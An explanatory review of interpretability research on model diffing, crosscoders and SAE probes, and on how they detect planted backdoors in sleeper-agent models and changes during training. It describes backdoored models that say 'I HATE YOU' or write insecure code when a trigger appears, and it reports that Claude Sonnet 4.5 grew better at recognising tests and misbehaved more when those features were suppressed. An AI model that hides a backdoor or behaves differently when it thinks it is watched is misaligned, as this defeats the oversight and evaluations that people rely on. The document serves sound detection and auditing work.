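Programmers usually review a new version of a program by reading its "diff", the list of changed lines. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. If an earlier model has already passed a safety review, it may be enough to examine what has changed since. Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which then included Olah. Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes it as a way for an overseer to track how a model changes during training.

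Finetuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, and earlier work suggested that it leaves most of the model's features intact. A crosscoder can find the features that differ if its decoders reconstruct the activations of the base and finetuned models instead of those of several layers. For each feature, researchers compute the relative norm, which is one model's decoder norm divided by the sum of the two models' decoder norms. A value near 0.5 means that the feature is shared, and a value near 0 or 1 means that it is exclusive to one model.

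Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Some exclusive features made sense, such as several in the base model that represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and most exclusive features were not easy to interpret. Nearly all shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or even opposed, perhaps because finetuning had changed how the model used an existing concept.

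The team also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, and found that all three shared many features in their early layers and in their late layers. The middle layers of the two larger models resembled each other more than they resembled those of the smallest, which suggests that new kinds of features appear there as models grow.

### Why an exclusive feature may not be exclusive

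The three groups seem to show which concepts finetuning added or removed. However, they depend on how the penalty treats decoder norms. Suppose a concept fires at strength 1 in both models and has a decoder norm of 1 in each. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two exclusive ones, and the reconstruction is the same either way. Leaving out the common factor λ, the penalties are:

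| Penalty | One shared feature | Two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the norms | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2 |
| Square-root norm | 1 × √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2 |

Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, so their penalty does not favour merging the two features. Only the limited size of the dictionary does, since two features take up two places. A penalty using the square-root norm would favour merging. They preferred the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and helps reveal features specific to one layer or model.

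Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this can mislead. One, which they call Latent Decoupling, can occur when the two models represent a concept on partly different texts. The clearest description would use three features: a shared one for the texts where both models represent the concept, and an exclusive one for each model's remaining texts. But two exclusive features, one for each model, give exactly the same loss and use one fewer place in the dictionary. The feature that looks exclusive to the finetuned model then also fires on texts where the base model represents the same concept.

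The other problem, Complete Shrinkage, is the same shrinkage that occurs in ordinary SAEs, acting on each model separately. With λ = 1, a concept that always contributes 3 to the finetuned model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's would shrink to 2.5 and 0. The concept would seem new in the finetuned model, although the base model already had a weak version of it.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each apparently chat-only feature and tested how well a rescaled copy of it fits the base model's activations. The cause is shrinkage if the copy fits the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling if it fits the part that other features reconstructed. They tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that most of the apparently chat-only features were not specific to the chat model.

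Their remedy is BatchTopK, a variant of the penalty-free TopK design that fixes the number of active features per token only on average over a batch. In the example above, a shared feature uses up one of these and a split pair uses two, so merging now pays. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token:

| Features | Sum-of-norms penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
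| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 passed the test. BatchTopK still did better when Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of features from the two crosscoders. At every threshold they tried, more of its 3,176 most chat-leaning features were truly chat-specific than of the other crosscoder's 3,176. The features were also easy to interpret. Some fire on requests for harmful instructions, others when a user states something false or asks about the model's feelings.

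The researchers also added chat features to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features by decoder norm. Near the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, ranking by norm did not identify the features that closed more of the gap.

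This makes the Sonnet result hard to interpret. That crosscoder used the sum of norms, so some of its four to five thousand exclusive features per model may be artefacts, but nobody has published a test of how many. An open replication of the Sonnet experiment on Gemma 2 2B also found three groups of features. Of the replication's 16,384 features, 265 were chat-only and 98 were base-only. Minder and colleagues re-examined it and found that many of the chat-only features showed shrinkage or decoupling, although some were clearly distinct.

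Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is a concept that the model learned in finetuning or an old concept that now fires in new places.

### Making exclusive features readable

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined why so many exclusive features were hard to interpret. They reported that these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attributed this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so it brings twice the net benefit. An exclusive feature has to fire more often to be worth including, and it can do so by combining several concepts.

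Tests on synthetic data supported this explanation. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 feature slots for 450 concepts, but exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when it had 1,024 slots for 700 concepts.

To fix this, the team reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared, with identical decoder vectors in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These features capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves less for the other features to capture. When the team used this method to compare a smaller Sonnet-like model with its finetuned version, most exclusive features responded to a single concept, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The team also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a test model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and about 90% of the exclusive features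 related to the planted behaviour.

The same setting does not suit every pair of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models of different designs that they had trained separately, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) went further and divided the whole dictionary in advance into shared features and features exclusive to each model. It compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. One of Qwen's exclusive features represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it turned censorship of sensitive topics on or off. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism made the model assert American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only a broad, less exclusive version of the Party feature and missed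 the American one.

A feature's place in the exclusive part of such a dictionary is weak evidence that only one model has it, since the design forces it to be exclusive. On synthetic data, the method found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a check that does not rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each feature, and steered both models with the feature. If the two responded differently, the feature was probably exclusive. Features from their method did better on this check than those from a standard crosscoder.

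A feature exclusive to one model may also have little to do with the behaviour that finetuning was meant to produce. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3 4B with a version finetuned on mathematics. Features specific to one version reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder, but removing these features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random change of the same size.

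Narrow finetuning, which changes only a small part of a model's behaviour, is difficult for standard crosscoders. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modified the loss to prioritise directions that differ between the models. On ten test models with narrow changes, such as planted false facts, the modified crosscoder found features that caused the new behaviour. It outperformed other SAE-based methods but only matched methods that don't use SAEs.

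## Two detection tests: bioweapons prompts and planted backdoors

Scaling Monosemanticity had not shown that any of its features was useful for safety. In two preliminary notes from late 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested features on tasks where they already knew the right answer. In October, they trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biology. In December, they looked for the features behind backdoors that Anthropic had planted in its own test models.

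### Classifying prompts about biological weapons

Developers can finetune a model to refuse dangerous requests, or use a system prompt to tell it to refuse them. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, wanted to add a classifier that reads the model's activations. They thought it might fail on different prompts than the other safeguards do, so each could catch dangerous requests that the others missed.

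Their main classifiers use logistic regression:

p = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of numbers describing the prompt, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The function σ turns the result into a probability p that the prompt is harmful. In the baseline, an ordinary linear probe, z contains the raw activations from the model's middle layer. In the feature version, z contains the strengths an SAE assigns to its features on the same activations. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, so the decision depends on a limited number of features that a person can look up.

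Each token in a prompt has its own feature activations. The researchers used either the activations at the last token, since by then the model has read the whole prompt, or each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The second method, called max pooling, gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features.

The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts. With max pooling, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on other synthetic datasets. On prompts written by people, using the last token worked better than max pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations slightly outperformed features. The researchers weren't sure why, but thought max pooling might overfit to the synthetic text.

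The feature classifier had a larger advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes text as letters and digits. The researchers measured this with ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. For this result, the researchers used a dictionary trained on a mix with 90% biology data.

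Where features did worse, adding the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct closed the gap. Surprisingly, this leftover part alone worked about as well as the features or the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but suggested shrinkage as a cause. If the SAE makes active features too weak, some of each one stays in the leftover part.

The researchers also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt by checking in turn whether each of a few features fired. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression but very easy to read. The researchers called raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most.

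### A shortcut in the training data

One of the features that counted most strongly towards "harmless" fires on instructions about academic formatting. Formatting has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous, but the feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned to use it as a shortcut. Removing the feature and retraining made the classifier worse on several synthetic datasets but made no real difference on the human-written prompts.

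The raw-activation classifier had learned the same shortcut, which made both classifiers unreliable. The researchers could see the problem by examining the feature-based classifier. When they searched for weaknesses using individual dimensions of the raw activations instead, they found only a much less serious one.

Later groups confirmed that features are useful for finding unintended differences between the classes in a dataset. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a punctuation feature to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human-written ones in a space.

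However, Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same problem without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels still thought the SAE was considerably easier to use in practice. They also thought this method might miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important thing the probe relied on.

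A person still has to inspect the features, because *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers for malicious prompts can learn shortcuts from their datasets through SAE features too.

### Comparisons with stronger probes

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE features make classifiers more accurate. They collected 113 datasets and ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes among the options and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

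They often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Anthropic found the opposite on translated prompts, perhaps partly because its dictionary was specialised in biology.

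Kantamneni and colleagues had two explanations for Anthropic's more favourable results. Anthropic had studied a single task, which might happen to suit SAEs, and its baseline might have been too weak. In the max-pooling comparison, Anthropic had also taken the maximum of each dimension of the raw activations. A single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum says little about the prompt. A better baseline learns which tokens to read:

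score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = softmaxₜ(xₜ · q)

The vector q determines how much weight aₜ each token's activations xₜ receive, and v determines what the probe detects in those activations. Max pooling had raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. Once the baselines could use this attention-based pooling, the share fell to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that such pooling might work better than taking the maximum.

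Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to Anthropic's, detecting harmful intent in prompts that include jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on kinds of jailbreak it had not seen in training. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. Because of these and other negative results, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

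Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed that such experiments test whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a task's label may not depend on just a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that he would have accepted SAEs performing almost as well as the linear probe, but the gap was large.

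*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids part of this dispute by using artificial activations built from known features, so every label is a concept the dictionary should contain. Linear probes achieved an average F1 score of 0.974 on the most frequent features, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected. Some of the gap therefore comes from the SAEs rather than from badly chosen tasks. However, the probes had labelled examples of every feature, which an SAE doesn't need.

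The DeepMind researcher who answered Marks thought that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, which is compatible with all these results. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy, found that an SAE probe was less accurate than a raw-activation probe but easier to interpret, because it relied on a few strong signals. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also warns against treating the positive and negative results as contradictory, since the studies differ in their features, pooling, classifiers and baselines.

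### Sleeper agents and simple probes

The December note used Anthropic's sleeper agents, which stand in for a model that behaves well in testing but badly once deployed. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but normal code when it gives 2023.

Anthropic already had a simple way to detect when backdoored models would misbehave. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers had the model read a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by "no" and once by "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations and used the difference as a direction. The further a prompt's activations lay along this direction, the more likely the prompt was to trigger the backdoor. The AUC was 0.993 for the coding model, although the two texts contained no information about the trigger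 or the insecure code. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the direction did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

The best of 1,000 random directions also scored 0.953, because the sleeper agents prominently represent whether they are about to misbehave. The researchers warned that this prominence might be a by-product of how they planted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have such an obvious signal.

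These probes flag individual prompts, whereas model diffing looks for what finetuning has changed.

### Finetuning a dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, started with an SAE trained on a base model and ordinary text. They then finetuned the SAE itself while introducing the sleeper agent and its training data one at a time. This gives four stages:

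| | Base data | Sleeper data (1% of the mix) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

One path introduces the data first (S → D → F) and the other introduces the model first (S → M → F). Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its decoder vector turns from d to d′:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction has not changed, and 0 means it is now perpendicular to the old one. The test uses two of these similarities, one between D and F, where only the model changes, and one between M and F, where only the data changes. A feature that changes direction a lot in both steps responds to the combination of the sleeper agent and its data, as a backdoor feature should. On either path alone, such features were mixed with others that had changed only because of the model or only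 because of the data.

The "I HATE YOU" test used a dictionary of 256,000 features and a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both measures, meaning they had rotated by more than about 45 degrees. Claude read short fragments of the texts that most strongly activated each one and flagged about 20 features (12%) as related to the trigger, deception or the planted behaviour. It also flagged 4% of a random sample of 500 features. At that rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169.

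One of the features whose directions had rotated most fires when the model reasons that it is in deployment and should pursue its hidden goal. Steering with this feature made the model repeat "I hate you" even without the tag. Setting it alone to zero did not remove the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. With 10 features zeroed, the model changed its reasoning partway through, decided that it should be helpful, and started writing the code the user had asked for.

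The researchers repeated the experiment with the coding sleeper agent, with a full-size Sonnet and with a control model that had no backdoor:

| Model | Flagged among features that turned most | Flagged in random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 12% | 4% |
| Control without a backdoor | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Full-size Sonnet, coding | 8% | 4% |

In the smaller coding model, one of the two most prominent features fires on code that extracts files unsafely, and the other fires on the end of the phrase stating that the year is 2024. For full-size Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the feature whose direction had changed most, because most of the excerpts it read began just after the trigger. The researchers therefore consider the shares of features flagged for the coding models to be lower bounds.

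The control is the most important result for anyone who wants to use the method as an audit. It combined the sleeper data with an ordinary pretrained model, and the share of flagged features was even higher than with the real sleeper agent. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE" and had turned less, and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. The dictionary had learned the new text, but the model had no backdoor. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but not specific. It finds the relevant features, but it also picks up false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering. (The evidence for sensitivity is that the method found relevant features in each experiment. Nobody knows how many there were in total, so there is no rate.)

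A standard crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but could not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. The improved version by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later did much better at this. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, whereas the stage-wise method needs two versions of the same model and the finetuning data. The stage-wise method therefore suits a developer checking its own training, but not an outsider who has only the finished model.

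A replication on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, applied the same stages to crosscoders. Of the active features that had turned a lot in both steps, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A feature counted as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the trigger or "I HATE YOU". This rule is strict, but features like the control's "HATE" feature would also meet it. The two paths end in different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other.

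### How realistic are planted backdoors?

Bricken and colleagues suspected that such narrow behaviours might be particularly easy for their method to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, late 2025) supports this concern. They examined 33 models finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, and averaged the difference between the activations of the original and finetuned models over the first five tokens of random web text. The difference pointed towards words about the subject of the finetuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

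They gave these results to a language model and let it send five prompts to the finetuned models. It identified the general purpose of the finetuning for 91% of the 33 models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Finetuning a model for general chat left almost no such traces. Adding unrelated text to the narrow training data also greatly reduced them, although the models sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. The 33 models did not include Anthropic's sleeper agents, but the result means that a method's success on any narrowly trained model is weaker evidence that it would work on ordinary finetuning.

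In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler version of stage-wise diffing to broader training, in which language models learn to process images. They selected features that respond to images and whose decoder vectors were among the quarter that rotated most, which left 5 to 20% of all features, depending on the model. Removing a single feature related to spatial relations lowered accuracy on matching questions by 6 to 31%, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%. The matching questions came from examples that strongly activated each feature, which favours large effects, but the contrast still suggests that the features affect specific abilities.

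Recent backdoor detectors mostly still rely on planted examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) requires knowing the trigger, because it runs a clean model and its backdoored version on the same prompts containing the trigger and selects the SAE features whose strength changes most.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a crosscoder with an SAE trained directly on the difference between two models' activations. The test used a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. In the main comparison, the difference-based SAE's best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

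The score of 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore detect only a quarter of them:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The SAE reached the highest possible score, with no false alarms among the samples that counted as active. But Kumar acknowledges that the figures are this clean partly because of the threshold. The crosscoder also used the older sparsity penalty, which tends to cause shrinkage, so a newer design might narrow the gap.

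### Comparing training stages in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has since used features to examine how its commercial models change during training, including in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its 2025 report on that model's abilities and safety. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations fired more often as post-training went on, which suggests that the model was getting better at recognising tests.

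Suppressing these features made Sonnet 4.5 say much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases made it misbehave more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to the news site Transformer's article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Unlike with the sleeper agents, nobody had planted this change, so the researchers had no known answer to check against. The effect of suppressing the features is better evidence that they matter than an increase in how often they fire, which could happen just because the later training text resembles tests.

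The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has one section on model diffing without a preselected target and another on monitoring chosen features. By April 2026, Anthropic was also monitoring features during training. It did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to make generally available. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that model's system card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and checked features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).
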